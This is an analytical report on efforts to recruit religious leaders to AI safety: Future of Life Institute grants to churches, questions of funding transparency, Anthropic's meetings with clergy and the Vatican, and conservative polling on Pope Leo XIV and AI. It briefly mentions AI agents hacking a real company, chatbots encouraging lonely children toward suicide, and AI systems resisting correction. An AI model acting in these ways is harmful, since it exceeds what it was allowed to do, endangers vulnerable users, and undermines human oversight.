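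Of the 16 projects the institute chose, only three have summaries that come close to its central fear, extinction. One lists "existential questions" along with child safety, one mentions the risks of advanced AI, and New Polity's describes opposition to "inhuman powerful AI". The Gospel Coalition, by contrast, plans to discuss "theologically sound use of AI". Although the institute worries about superintelligence, it is paying for a good deal of work on chatbots and ministry, perhaps because churches want such work and perhaps in the hope that it will lead to the larger subject.

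Grant winners may not spend the money on political candidates or on lobbying as US law defines it, such as pressing a senator to vote for a bill. They may use it to teach pastors and hold events in the capital.

In its call for proposals, the institute also warned religious groups about power in the hands of "an unrepresentative secular elite", meaning the people who run AI companies. A conservative reader might think the phrase describes the institute too. Brian Boyd, the institute's US faith liaison, has said there is "some aspect of PR" to the companies' approaches to faith leaders (Arab Times (2026)).

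### AI and Faith

The institute also funds work with congregations through intermediaries. In October 2025 it backed a project by the Institute for Security and Technology, a mainly security-focused think tank, and AI and Faith, a network of scholars and technology professionals from five religious traditions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes a pilot in non-denominational evangelical churches in Southern California and in mosques in the San Francisco Bay Area and around Seattle. The partners plan discussion guides, short videos, reading lists and a hub that points members towards public consultations on AI. In March 2026 they named a steering committee of 13 experts in computer science, philosophy, theology and public policy (Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Religious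 Voices and Responsible AI Steering Committee* (2026)).

In AI and Faith's *Getting Up to Speed on AI&F's Strong 2025* (2025), the network's chairman, David Brenner, puts the shared grant at almost $500,000. It came from a different Future of Life Institute programme, on "multistakeholder engagement". The two partners named the Future of Life Institute in the headline of their announcement, but the project's web page, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Religious Voices and Responsible AI*, describes the aims and the pilot without mentioning the funder. A pastor who starts there, or who receives a discussion guide from a colleague, could use the material without knowing who paid for it.

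AI and Faith has other funding, and the largest grant it has described as its own is unconnected to effective altruism. The Murdock Trust, a foundation in the Pacific Northwest, gave it $360,000 over three years, which let it hire its first full-time director, the Presbyterian minister Greg Cootsona. In a fundraising appeal late in 2025, AI and Faith (2025) reported $359,000 in grants for the year so far and $92,000 from individuals, so grants made up about four-fifths of its income.

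AI and Faith also has ties to the technology industry. Glen Weyl, a Microsoft researcher, sits on its strategy and finance team. Brenner says efforts by Weyl and another Microsoft adviser led to the company's programme for religious communities. He also credits that programme with producing the Faith, Family and Technology Network, an informal coalition of think-tank staff, academics and funders that meets weekly. These ties give AI and Faith access to the people who build AI systems, but would worry conservatives who distrust big technology companies more than they distrust charities.

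### Organisers whose donors are unclear

The American Security Foundation, founded by Tyler Deaton, sponsored the Rome summit of October 2025. Deaton told Deseret News (2025) that AI was "currently the greatest threat to religious freedom", a framing conservatives would recognise. The foundation's executive director, Meredith Potter, said a follow-up meeting would consider how the group could support the tool that Elder Gerrit Gong, the Latter-day Saint apostle, had proposed for testing how AI models treat religion (Deseret News (2025)).

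Christian Daily named the foundation as host of the summit but did not identify its donors. The Future of Life Institute cites the Rome statement as a good example of religious leadership, but that does not show that the institute paid for it. These sources do not establish whether effective-altruist money funded the summit.

Some well-known conservatives signed the statement despite the uncertainty. The Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank in Washington, announced in *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025) that both men had signed in Rome. Anderson became known for opposing same-sex marriage. An American Catholic on the right would probably judge the statement more by his signature than by the name of an unfamiliar foundation.

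Brad Littlejohn, a conservative Protestant writer on technology, co-leads a network whose funding is also hard to trace. None of the 16 grants in the Future of Life Institute's religious archive matches the network, but it could have other support, including from the institute's other programmes.

It is also unclear who funds the hosts of other gatherings. Cardinal Silvano Tomasi's Communis Foundation brought Nobel laureates, cardinals and former officials to Rome in July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear war (Salesian Bulletin's *War and AI* (2026)). A professor at the Catholic University of America chaired one of the groups that drafted the closing declaration. Dana Humaid's Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities took part in a New York roundtable for the Faith–AI Covenant, which planned further meetings in cities including Beijing and Nairobi before a final summit in Abu Dhabi (International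 Business Times UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*). Those locations are unlikely to impress an America First audience, whoever funds the meetings.

### Companies at the Vatican

Microsoft and IBM signed the Rome Call, the Vatican's AI pledge, at its launch, and Cisco joined them in 2024. All three sent representatives to that July's signing in Hiroshima (Light of Truth). The RenAIssance Foundation promotes the pledge to AI companies, and its secretary general, Father Paolo Ciucci, works on AI at the Vatican's Academy for Life (Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative*). Executives from Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI went to the Vatican in November 2025 for a conference on children and AI. They met Pope Leo alongside Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after talking to a chatbot (Transformer's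 *Can the Pope spur meaningful action on AI?*).

Anthropic has gone furthest in consulting religious groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), the company announced that it had held discussions with scholars, clergy and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. It wanted their help with the "moral formation" of its AI model, Claude, and in particular with Claude's constitution, the document that sets out the values it tries to train into the model. Tallinn and Moskovitz, the critics' favourite targets, both invested in Anthropic, and Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021.

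As one example of a practical result, the company said that conversations about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience led its researchers to give Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. When they built the tool into the model's decisions, they measured markedly less misbehaviour on several internal tests. They did not yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The company ran these tests itself and published few details, so the example shows that its researchers acted on the conversations, but not that religious advice makes AI safer.

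Cootsona attended a meeting on March 30 and 31, 2026, with fourteen other Christian scholars and at least four Anthropic employees. His account for AI and Faith, *Near the Room Where it Happens*, is warm. He thought the staff were humble and was struck when one said, "We can't answer these big questions ourselves." But he wondered how a model could combine the advice a Catholic would give a despairing user, that he is a child of God and can repent, with the advice a Buddhist would give, that there is no soul to despair over.

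Brian Patrick Green, the Santa Clara ethicist who later endorsed the industry's warnings about AI, also took part in the meetings. He told Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* that they were "not ethics washing", meaning that the company was not using religion to improve its image. He conceded that participants had asked what they were supposed to do with what they had learned. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, doubted that sincerity was the right test and preferred to judge companies by what they do, given their business incentives.

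### The encyclical launch and the lobbying report

Vatican officials wanted an AI company represented at the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* on May 25, 2026. Cardinal Michael Czerny first invited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who declined, and Christopher Olah, another co-founder, went instead. In his speech, Olah said that every leading AI company, including his own, works under incentives that "can sometimes conflict with doing the right thing" (Olah (2026), *Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*). He named commercial pressure, geopolitics, pride and ambition, and asked for critics whom those incentives could not sway.

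Within about a week Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion and had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. The Indian Express' *Did Pope Leo’s AI encyclical give Anthropic a legitimacy boost* asked whether the Vatican had helped. The Vatican can hardly have caused the deal, because investors do not arrange a $65 billion round in a few days. But the company did gain something its rivals lacked, as Paolo Carozza, a law professor at Notre Dame and co-chair of Meta's oversight board, said in comments that Antena 3's *De ce a stat fondatorul Anthropic alături de Papa Leon* took from The Guardian. He warned of "Vatican-washing" on both sides but came to think the dialogue was worth having. Anna Rowlands, a theologian on the launch panel, wrote that some people had feared the Vatican was being naive about corporate capture.

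On September 29, The New York Times published a long report by its religion correspondent, Elizabeth Dias. The Indian Express published part of it as *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026). Dias, who interviewed Olah and 20 religious and philosophical thinkers, wrote that Anthropic had required many of its guests to sign nondisclosure agreements. She also wrote that the meetings were meant to raise the possibility that AI models are conscious, in addition to their purpose of moral formation. The company's public account in May had not mentioned consciousness.

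Olah entered the Catholic world through Peter Singer, the philosopher who inspired effective altruism. Olah wanted to meet Charles Camosy, a moral theologian at the Catholic University of America, and Singer introduced them. This is awkward for anyone hoping to keep religious work on AI separate from effective altruism. Camosy and Singer have known each other for years and disagree about a great deal, so the introduction doesn't prove a shared agenda, but a hostile writer could easily present it as evidence of one.

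According to Dias, Olah read an advance copy of the encyclical a few days before the launch and was so alarmed by Leo's position on AI consciousness that he proposed pulling out. Leo had written that AI systems "do not undergo experiences" and have no body, joy, pain or moral conscience. Olah went to Rome anyway. There, he and his colleagues privately urged Leo's advisers not to dismiss the idea that AI models might be conscious, according to the passage of the Times report quoted in Catholic Culture's *Anthropic cofounder made case to Vatican that AI could be conscious*. The newspaper's sources were two participants, according to *NYT*, a commentary in the Catholic newsletter Letters from Leo.

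That account is narrower than some retellings. It describes a request to take a possibility seriously, made after Leo had signed the text, so the advisers could hardly have rewritten the passage. The pope's view did not change. Relevant's *Sam Altman Is ‘Very Uncomfortable’ With People Treating AI Like a Religion* (2026) notes that Altman's much-quoted post that week, which Mint presented as an effort to distance OpenAI from the affair, did not name Anthropic or the pope.

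Anthropic declined to discuss the Vatican conversations (The News International's *Could AI be conscious?*), but Olah told Dias that he was "genuinely uncertain" whether AI models are conscious and only wanted people to reach the right answer. The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* adds that he felt responsible for voicing his concerns. In his launch speech, he had described finding internal states in the models that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief. He said he didn't know what this meant but that it deserved further discernment.

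The private approach still drew criticism from David Decosimo, a theologian at the University of North Carolina, who complained that the company had courted religious leaders under nondisclosure agreements while "wining & dining them to the max". Dias described a tasting-menu dinner, and the guests' gifts included a coffee mug and a bound copy of Claude's constitution. These favours were small, and the secrecy probably did more harm, because scholars who cannot repeat what a company told them cannot easily show that they stayed independent.

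Camosy told an interviewer that he left the conversations more certain than when he arrived that Claude has no significant moral status.

On the right, the report helped the pope. The Blaze's *They begged the pope to treat their AI like a person* (2026), from the media company that Glenn Beck founded, called his refusal "a huge victory for humans". The article overstates Anthropic's claim by saying the company insists that Claude is sentient, when Olah had said he was uncertain. But an outlet whose readers had no particular reason to like a pope who wants AI regulation praised him for standing up to a company that the Pentagon had blacklisted. If Leo had softened the passage at Olah's private request, the outlet would have had a very different story to report.

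### Two earlier disputes about money

American evangelicals have argued before about who funds religious advocacy. In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the megachurch pastor Rick Warren, launched the Evangelical Climate Initiative with a statement calling for federal limits on carbon dioxide emissions. The New York Times reported at the time that the initiative's supporters included the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the Hewlett Foundation. The Institute on Religion and Democracy, a conservative Christian group in Washington, put Hewlett's grant at $475,000 and pointed out that the foundation also funded family planning and abortion-rights groups.

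The critics were right about the money, which nobody had hidden, but they had no evidence that the foundation had bought anyone's opinion or that any signatory had softened on abortion. Many evangelicals objected to the association itself, because abortion mattered far more to them than climate change.

It is hard to say how much the funding hurt the leaders, because the opposition began before the statement appeared. More than 20 conservative figures, including James Dobson of Focus on the Family, had already asked the National Association of Evangelicals to take no position on climate change. Its president and its Washington lobbyist, Richard Cizik, kept their names off the statement. In 2007 Dobson and others urged the association to rein Cizik in, but its board refused. Cizik resigned at the end of 2008 over a radio interview in which he expressed support for same-sex civil unions. The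 funding gave opponents a good argument, but no one has shown that it ended a career.

The immigration dispute did more lasting damage. The Evangelical Immigration Table, a coalition that included the National Association of Evangelicals and the Southern Baptists' ERLC, began in 2012 and campaigned for immigration reform in 2013 while the Senate debated a bill. Breitbart and the Institute on Religion and Democracy alleged that George Soros, the liberal financier, was paying for it.

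The Table's link to Soros was indirect. The Table was not a legal entity, and the National Immigration Forum, an advocacy group that had received grants from Soros's foundation, handled money for its advertising. The Table's organisers denied that any of Soros's money had paid for their work. Its members had also held their views before the coalition existed. The National Association of Evangelicals passed a resolution on immigration in 2009, and in 2011 Southern Baptist delegates called for a path to legal status.

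The dispute continued. The author Eric Metaxas asked the Table to take his name off its statement. More than a decade later, Megan Basham revived the charge in her bestseller *Shepherds for Sale* (2024), in which she accuses evangelical leaders of trading their beliefs for progressive money and approval. The book covers climate as well as immigration. In June 2025, about 43% of Southern Baptist delegates voted to abolish the ERLC. The commission's opponents had been able to use the Soros story for twelve years, but it explains only part of that vote because they had many other complaints, including the commission's position on abortion laws and its criticism of Trump.

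### Does a funder's reputation attach to the messenger?

Much of this spending rests on the hope that churchgoers will judge a warning by the pastor who gives it, without thinking about the foundation that printed his study guide. Most probably do. Few of them read grant archives, and someone who has trusted his pastor through weddings and funerals has better evidence about him than any website could offer.

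In the invented example used earlier, a pastor changed 20 minds and a secular spokesman about 7. If the pastor lost some of the listeners who trusted him because they learned of the funding, and nothing else changed, he would still do better than the spokesman until he had lost nearly two-thirds of them. A funder counting only changed minds about AI might reasonably accept that risk.

The pastor risks more than the funder, because he could lose the trust he relies on when he preaches about anything else. The climate and immigration disputes show that ordinary members seldom discover the funding for themselves. Rival leaders and sympathetic media find it and tell them, usually in the middle of a political fight, and even an indirect link is enough for an attack. The Future of Life Institute's grants are more exposed than the Table's money was, because the institute names its religious programme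 openly and the link is direct. Critics cannot accuse it of concealment, but openness did not protect the Climate Initiative.

The damage from a funder's reputation seems to depend partly on what else the funder supports. Hewlett's abortion grants were worse for evangelicals than its views on carbon, and Singer's opinions on infanticide could do similar damage in a dispute over AI. It also depends on whether the messenger held his position before the money came. Leo XIV was talking about AI two days after his election, a year before he shared a stage with Anthropic, and he then refused what the company's co-founder wanted. A small ministry that first mentions superintelligence in the month its grant arrives would find it much harder to answer the accusation that the funding shaped its views, even if its pastor had worried about the subject for years.

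## Do American conservatives trust these religious messengers?

A messenger can lose an audience over politics as well as money. Pope Leo XIV published his encyclical on AI only weeks after a public quarrel with President Trump over the war in Iran, in which most Republicans sided with the president. Nearly half of Republicans still like the pope, and at least half already think AI is moving too fast. It is less clear whether they would trust him on AI, because pollsters have usually asked about the pope and AI separately.

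### The quarrel over Iran

In April 2026, Leo spoke out against the US war with Iran and blamed it on a "delusion of omnipotence" among leaders he did not name. Trump replied on social media that the pope was "WEAK on Crime, and terrible for Foreign Policy", and Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, joined the dispute. Trump then told the conservative broadcaster Hugh Hewitt that Leo thought it was fine for Iran to have a nuclear weapon and was "endangering a lot of Catholics", as IBTimes UK's *Loyalty to MAGA Over the Pope?* recounts. Leo had never said this. He answered that the Church had opposed all nuclear weapons for years, and that anyone criticising him for preaching the Gospel should do it truthfully.

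Americans as a whole sided with Pope Leo. In an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll, 66% reacted positively to Leo's request that people press Congress to work for peace, while 57% reacted negatively to Trump's post about Leo and nuclear weapons (IBTimes UK's *Vatican Backlash* (2026)). But when YouGov asked people whom they agreed with more about the war, Republicans chose Trump and Vance over Leo by 66% to 10%. Protestants leaned slightly towards Trump and Vance, by 44% to 39%, and Catholics leaned towards Leo, by 42% to 31%.

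But when YouGov also showed people three of Leo's remarks, which called for diplomacy, honest dialogue and an end to the violence, more Republicans agreed than disagreed with each one. Many evidently liked the pope's words about peace but still backed the president when they had to choose between the two men. The same could happen with AI, since Trump has called its dangers a hoax.

Religious conservatives were less loyal to Trump over an AI-generated image that he posted, and then deleted, during the quarrel. It showed him in robes, laying a glowing hand on a sick man. Among conservatives who attend services at least weekly, 67% disliked or hated it, compared with 48% of those who seldom or never attend. Churchgoers will apparently break with Trump over something they find irreverent, but they may not see a war or a policy on AI that way.

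### What conservatives think of Leo

The Pew Research Center measured Catholics' opinions of Leo before and after the quarrel. In August 2025, 84% of Catholic Republicans viewed him favourably and 6% unfavourably. Between May 26 and June 1, 2026, Pew surveyed 9,750 adults, including 1,848 Catholics, and found that 72% of Catholic Republicans viewed him favourably and 22% unfavourably (Smith, 2026, *Most U.S. Catholics view Pope Leo favorably*). Pew counts independents who lean Republican in this group, which would make it about 830 people, with a margin of error of roughly 5 points. The 12-point fall is therefore unlikely to be chance. Favourable views among Catholic Democrats fell less, from 89% to 84%.

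Unfavourable views of Leo rose by 16 points, more than favourable views fell, so some of his new critics probably had no opinion of him the year before. They had heard little about him until his fight with a president they had voted for.

The timing suggests that the quarrel caused the change, but Pew's two surveys were ten months apart, and Leo had also criticised American immigration policy, calling the treatment of migrants "extremely disrespectful". The encyclical can have had little effect, because the second survey began the day after the Vatican published it.

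Catholic Republicans were divided over the dispute between Leo and Trump. In a Pew survey, 39% said Leo had been too critical of the Trump administration, and 32% said Trump had been too critical of Leo. Both figures include the 11% who faulted both men, while 40% faulted neither.

Catholic Republicans like Leo less than they liked Francis at a similar stage. *One Year In, Pope Leo XIV Reveals Political Divides Among U.S. Catholics*, from the polling organisation Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), reports that 67% of them liked Leo in 2026, compared with 90% who liked Francis in 2015, two years into his papacy. PRRI lists independents separately, which may be why its figure for Leo is lower than Pew's. Francis later lost support among Catholic Republicans, who came to like him less than Catholic Democrats did. A new pope seems to begin with goodwill from both parties and lose some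 of it among Republicans as his positions become known.

Most American conservatives are not Catholic, so whether a pope can reach them depends more on what non-Catholic conservatives think of Leo. PRRI surveyed more than 5,000 adults in the first half of May 2026, after the quarrel and before the encyclical. The figures below, from PRRI's *Competing Visions of America at 250* (2026), are the percentages with a favourable view of each man.

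| Group | Pope Leo XIV | Donald Trump |
|---|---|---|
| All Americans | 56 | 34 |
| Republicans | 47 | 79 |
| Catholic Republicans | 67 | 76 |
| White Catholics | 75 | 46 |
| White evangelical Protestants | 41 | 67 |
| White Protestants who are not evangelical | 61 | 48 |
| Hispanic Protestants | 35 | 37 |
| Latter-day Saints | 47 | 44 |

About four in ten white evangelicals like Pope Leo. That is a large share given that their churches broke with Rome five centuries ago and that Leo had just been arguing with President Trump, whom they mostly support. Still, a message under Leo's name starts at a disadvantage with white evangelicals, the largest religious group in the Republican Party. Hispanic Protestants, many of whose families left the Catholic Church, like him even less, though they don't like Trump any better.

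The Hewlett Foundation helped fund PRRI's survey, and conservatives attacked the foundation's grant for evangelical climate work in 2006, so a sceptic might want a second source. YouGov's figures are a little worse for Leo. In its poll of May 29 to June 1, 42% of Republicans and 37% of Trump voters viewed him favourably, against 79% of Democrats (Catholic Culture's *Survey* (2026)).

Leo is more popular among Republicans who do not call themselves MAGA supporters. In YouGov's April poll, his net rating (favourable minus unfavourable) was +14 among this group, −27 among those who do call themselves MAGA supporters, and −13 among Republicans overall. Non-MAGA Republicans are worth reaching, but they were already more likely to disagree with the president, and a campaign that persuaded only them would not change the views of his base.

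These ratings measure opinions of Leo as a person, which can differ a lot from trust in him on a particular subject. A Catholic Republican may love the pope but think he knows nothing about computers, and an evangelical may resent what he said about Iran but agree with him that a chatbot is not a friend.

### Agreeing with the pope without knowing it

The same late-May poll came closest to testing agreement with Leo's views on AI. The Economist/YouGov (2026) gave 1,604 adult citizens five statements about AI, lightly edited from public remarks, without saying who had made them. Two came from the pope. Respondents agreed by 83% to 7% that AI feels neither joy nor pain and has no inner understanding of things such as love and work, and by 61% to 22% that people can embrace AI to relieve suffering so long as they keep their capacity for relationship and love.

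YouGov (2026) did not break these answers down by party in its article, but it weights its sample so that about a third is Republican. Even if everyone who disagreed with the pope's first sentence was Republican, they would make up only about a fifth of Republicans. YouGov also reports that people who liked Leo and people who disliked him agreed with his statements at similar rates, and concludes that his ideas about AI are less polarizing than other aspects of his papacy.

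That conclusion is reasonable, but the poll cannot show that Leo persuaded anyone. His encyclical was a few days old, and most respondents had probably not read it. They agreed with the sentence because they already thought so or because it sounded sensible. If YouGov had printed his name above it, some Republicans might have liked it less and some Catholics more. To test this, a pollster would have to show the name to a randomly chosen half of the sample and compare the two halves' answers. To test whether the sentence itself changed anyone's views, the pollster would also need a group that never saw it.

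The choice of sentences also matters, because neither mentions danger and even the president's most enthusiastic supporter of AI could agree with both. Someone who believes that a machine feels nothing may want strict laws on AI or no laws at all. The alarming statement on the list came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has argued for years that superintelligence would be fatal. He said that if anybody builds a superintelligence, "everyone on earth will die". Only 22% agreed, and 50% disagreed. Americans were much more likely to accept the pope's account of what AI is than Yudkowsky's account of what it will do. This suggests that preachers who stay close to the encyclical will win agreement more easily but have more trouble turning it into support for limits on superintelligence.

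### Conservatives were already worried

In the late-May YouGov poll, 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly, as did 71% of Democrats and 59% of independents. These Republicans had reached the messenger's first conclusion before most of them had heard him, so that warning is useful only to the remaining third.

In October the Associated Press and the research centre NORC published a similar poll, which found a wider party gap. About three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The national figure barely changed, from 65% in the first poll to 64% in the second. Republicans and Democrats may have moved apart between the polls, after Trump rejected calls for a slowdown and his administration attacked the people making them. If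 so, Republican concern is weaker than it looked in May, and cues from the president can reduce it. But the two organisations use different samples and wording, which alone can produce a difference of this size, so the comparison is weak evidence until one of them repeats its own question.

Some of the October answers showed agreement across parties. About eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Support for protecting workers was about as high. A truck driver in rural Minnesota told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and then brought up the robots in *Terminator*. Many people have a roughly similar mix of worries about jobs and control.

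Fear of the worst outcomes also seems common, although the wording of the question changes the result a great deal. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll from late September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival and that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The 73% is more than three times the share who had agreed with Yudkowsky four months earlier, but his sentence left no room for doubt, and people can be concerned about a possibility without believing it certain. Recent events may also have raised concern, since OpenAI's agents had hacked a real company in July and several heads of AI companies had asked for a slower pace by the time of the Quinnipiac poll. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, added that people worried much more about other people using AI to do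 harm than about AI itself threatening humans.

In a survey of 1,039 evangelicals by the research firms Grey Matter and Infinity Concepts, about seven in ten were concerned about the future because of AI, and about as many thought it was dangerous. But 38% had a negative view of AI overall, 28% were neutral and 25% were positive, and most called it simply a tool that people can use for good or evil (Outreach Magazine's *Evangelicals View AI with Cautious Optimism, New Study Reveals*). More than half expected it to make workplaces more efficient. People who see AI as a dangerous tool will want it used carefully, but may see no need to stop anyone from building better AI.

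Republicans are also more hopeful than other Americans about what AI will do for them. In YouGov's poll, 46% expected a positive effect on their own lives and 28% a negative one, while Democrats and independents leaned the other way. They put more weight than Democrats on economic growth and on competing with China, according to the AP. And few people of any party rank AI high among their concerns. The six issues that YouGov's *Trump's base keeps shrinking, plus polls on AI, Ebola, and more* (2026) lists as the most important to Americans run from inflation, which 32% named, down to immigration at 6%, and AI is not one of them. (YouGov may not have offered it as an answer.)

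A pastor who tells conservative churchgoers that AI is worrying will mostly be telling them what they already think. It would be more useful, but harder, to persuade them that losing control of AI would be worse than falling behind China, or that the issue should influence how they vote. The evangelical ministers who wrote to Trump in 2025 avoided the argument about China by agreeing that America had to win the race.

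### Do churchgoers want to hear it from the pulpit?

Many churchgoers do not want a sermon on AI. In September 2025, Lifeway Research, the research arm of a Southern Baptist publisher, surveyed 1,200 Protestants who attend church at least monthly (*Protestant Churchgoer Views On Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Asked whether they would value a sermon on how biblical principles apply to AI, 42% said yes, 43% said no and 15% were not sure. More respondents strongly disagreed (25%) than strongly agreed (14%).

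The people most open to such a sermon differ from the typical conservative churchgoer. Half of churchgoers under 30 and 53% of those between 30 and 49 would value one, compared with 38% of those aged 50 to 64 and 33% of those over 65. Men were more interested than women (51% to 34%), graduates more than people who had not gone beyond high school, and African Americans more than whites (51% to 39%). Older white churchgoers, who are more Republican than most of these groups, are among the least interested.

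But only 23% of people over 65 said they were unconcerned about AI's influence on Christianity, against 33% of those aged 30 to 49. Lifeway counts people as having evangelical beliefs if they strongly agree with four statements about the Bible and salvation. Of this group, 67% were concerned, compared with 55% of other Protestant churchgoers. Apparently some people worry about AI but would still rather hear sermons about something else. Lifeway did not ask why, but they may think a sermon should explain scripture, doubt that their pastor knows the subject, or suspect that discussing AI will bring in politics.

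Its survey of 1,003 pastors, from the same month, gives some support to the doubt about pastors' knowledge of AI. Only 10% used AI regularly and 32% were experimenting with it. Another 18% were waiting to see, 18% were avoiding it and 20% were ignoring it, according to Christianity Daily. Their main worries were about using AI as a tool, such as mistakes in what it writes (84%) and the difficulty of checking its sources (81%). A pastor can preach about pride and idolatry without having used a chatbot, but if he tries to explain why an AI system might resist correction, a congregant who works in software will probably know more than he does.

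Both surveys are a year old and predate the July hack and the warnings of September 2026. More churchgoers may want a sermon on AI now.

It is less clear how far evangelicals trust their pastors on public questions, and most of the evidence is indirect. In a 2019 Pew survey, American churchgoers had much more confidence in their clergy's advice on scripture and family life than on immigration or climate change. AI falls partly into each group, since a sermon on whether a teenager should confide in a chatbot is family advice, while one on licensing AI developers is much more like a sermon on climate change.

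More recently, most Americans told Pew that they wanted churches to stay out of politics, but 85% of white evangelicals said the Bible should have at least some influence on the country's laws (Christian Daily's *More Americans say religion is gaining influence*). A person can welcome a law that follows the Bible and still object when the pastor names a bill. Evangelicals already believe they know what the Bible requires on abortion, but the Bible doesn't mention AI. A preacher who wants a law on superintelligence therefore has to argue from the image of God or the Tower of Babel to a policy, and a listener can accept the scripture and dispute the conclusion.

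Evangelical pastors also compete with Trump for their congregations' trust. In April 2026, 67% of white evangelicals said Trump stood up at least to some extent for people with their religious beliefs, including 49% who said he did so a great deal or quite a bit (Pew Research Center's *Two-thirds of White evangelicals say Trump stands up at least some* (2026)). A quarter said he did little or nothing for them, and some others were only half convinced. A pastor in an ordinary evangelical church who contradicts the president on AI will have some support in the congregation, but more people will wonder why he raised the subject.

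### What conservative outlets made of it

Conservative writers mostly praised the encyclical's moral argument but were less enthusiastic about its politics. Several gave reasons for caring about AI that had little to do with the pope.

The day after the Vatican published the text, Robert Maginnis warned evangelicals that dismissing it as a Catholic document "would be a strategic mistake". Maginnis is a retired army officer and the senior fellow for national security at the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian lobby. His article, *The Vatican Enters the AI War* (2026), appeared on the council's news site, The Washington Stand. He argued that papal statements influence lawmakers, that Christians who stayed out of the debate would find its terms already settled, and that Southern Baptists had reached the same view of human dignity in 2023. He did not ask his readers to accept the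 pope's authority, and he quoted Genesis, Romans, Proverbs and Deuteronomy, as a Protestant readership would expect.

Maginnis also adapted the message. He used Leo's warning about concentrated power to discuss Chinese surveillance and Western social media, and he tied the passage on autonomous weapons to his own book on an AI cold war with China. He mentioned uncontrollable machines only when he quoted the pope's fear of weapons "practically beyond any human reach to govern them effectively". A reader of his article would come away thinking Leo was worried about China, children and Big Tech. Papal texts may usually reach evangelicals this way, through someone they trust who keeps the parts that suit them.

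Four weeks later the same site, The Washington Stand, reported on falling public approval of AI without mentioning Leo. *Americans’ Approval of Artificial Intelligence Is Plummeting* (2026) begins with company executives who had said in 2023 that AI might destroy humanity within five to ten years. It then covers chatbots that encouraged lonely children to kill themselves, automated scams, AI in schools, and the water and electricity that data centers use. Environmentalists usually make that last argument, and the reporter took it from Harvard Business Review. CBN News, part of the broadcasting network that the televangelist Pat Robertson founded, also cited the industry in *'Gambling with Our Lives'* (2026), under a headline about AI executives agreeing that the technology is developing dangerously fast. Both outlets attributed the frightening claim to the people building the technology.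 Executives may be more convincing on this point than any bishop because they have less reason to invent it.

The Blaze, which had praised Leo for refusing to treat AI as possibly conscious, was also friendly to the American bishops. *They met top tech experts behind closed doors* (2026) describes how about seven technology experts from four companies spoke to some 30 bishops for two and a half hours, under rules that keep the speakers' identities private, before the bishops set up their task force on AI. A quotation under the headline refers to people who "don't understand why the machines are doing certain things", which is close to the worry of AI safety researchers. The rest of the article is mostly about the bishops' plans and past requests, such as teaching dioceses how the technology works, protecting children online and keeping humans in charge of decisions about jobs and weapons.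 Its main practical example is hiring software, where a manager who cannot explain why the system rejected a qualified applicant is not really accountable for the decision. The article reports that the bishops' organization lobbies Congress for AI rules and does not suggest that this is a left-wing cause.

Daniel McCarthy, who edits the conservative journal *Modern Age*, wrote the most substantial criticism. In his syndicated column *Pope Leo Needs Trump to Tame AI*, he agrees with Leo that AI companies must answer to a higher authority, that a handful of executives have too much power and that the machines "don't do their own moral thinking". He disagrees about which authority it should be. Leo gives the United Nations and other international bodies a large role and, according to McCarthy, often downplays elected national governments. McCarthy thinks the Tower of Babel is at least as good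 an image of the UN as of AI. He also objects to Leo's list of partners, from labour organisations to scientists, because he thinks so many competing interests could never agree in time.

McCarthy wants a strong, nationally elected president who can decide quickly. He argues that any workable regulation would need the support of Trump and his voters, so Pope Leo should have written for them and "needs to learn to speak their language". McCarthy does not want Leo to change Catholic teaching to suit the president, but he thinks Leo went beyond the necessary disagreements by taking up a liberal and internationalist agenda, including global warming.

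The polling gives McCarthy some support, since people who dislike Leo agree with his sentences on AI when they do not know who wrote them. He is probably right that frequent references to the UN give a Trump voter an easy reason to stop reading. But a pope writes for more than a billion Catholics, most of whom live outside the United States, and for many of them an international agreement is the only way to influence companies in California. Popes have praised the UN since the 1960s, so Leo did not adopt that language from American liberals.

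The proposal to appeal to Trump, the strong executive McCarthy has in mind, faces a larger difficulty. Trump had called the pope weak on crime a few weeks before the encyclical came out, and by September he was promising not to rein in AI. Leo might have failed to win him over even if he had left out the UN and the climate. A bishop or pastor who has never quarrelled with Trump might get a better hearing from Trump's voters, at least until he asks for something Trump has refused.

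## When religious leaders take a political position, do their followers change their minds?

Pope Francis, like Pope Leo XIV after him, wrote an encyclical about an issue American politicians were fighting over. In *Laudato Si'*, his June 2015 encyclical on the environment, he accepted the scientific consensus on global warming, said the poor would suffer most from it, and called action a moral duty. Most Republican politicians disagreed with him, so conservative Catholics found their pope and their party on opposite sides.

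Several teams of researchers surveyed Americans before and after the encyclical, and others ran experiments with the pope's name or picture. Researchers have also studied evangelical leaders and immigration, and scientists who are Christian and speak about climate change and vaccines. In *Religious Elite Cues, Internal Division, and the Impact of Pope Francis*, Buckley (2020) asked whether leaders of a divided religious community unite its members or divide them further when they take a position. Researchers have found some of both, and in several cases hardly any effect.

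### How *Laudato Si'* reached Catholics

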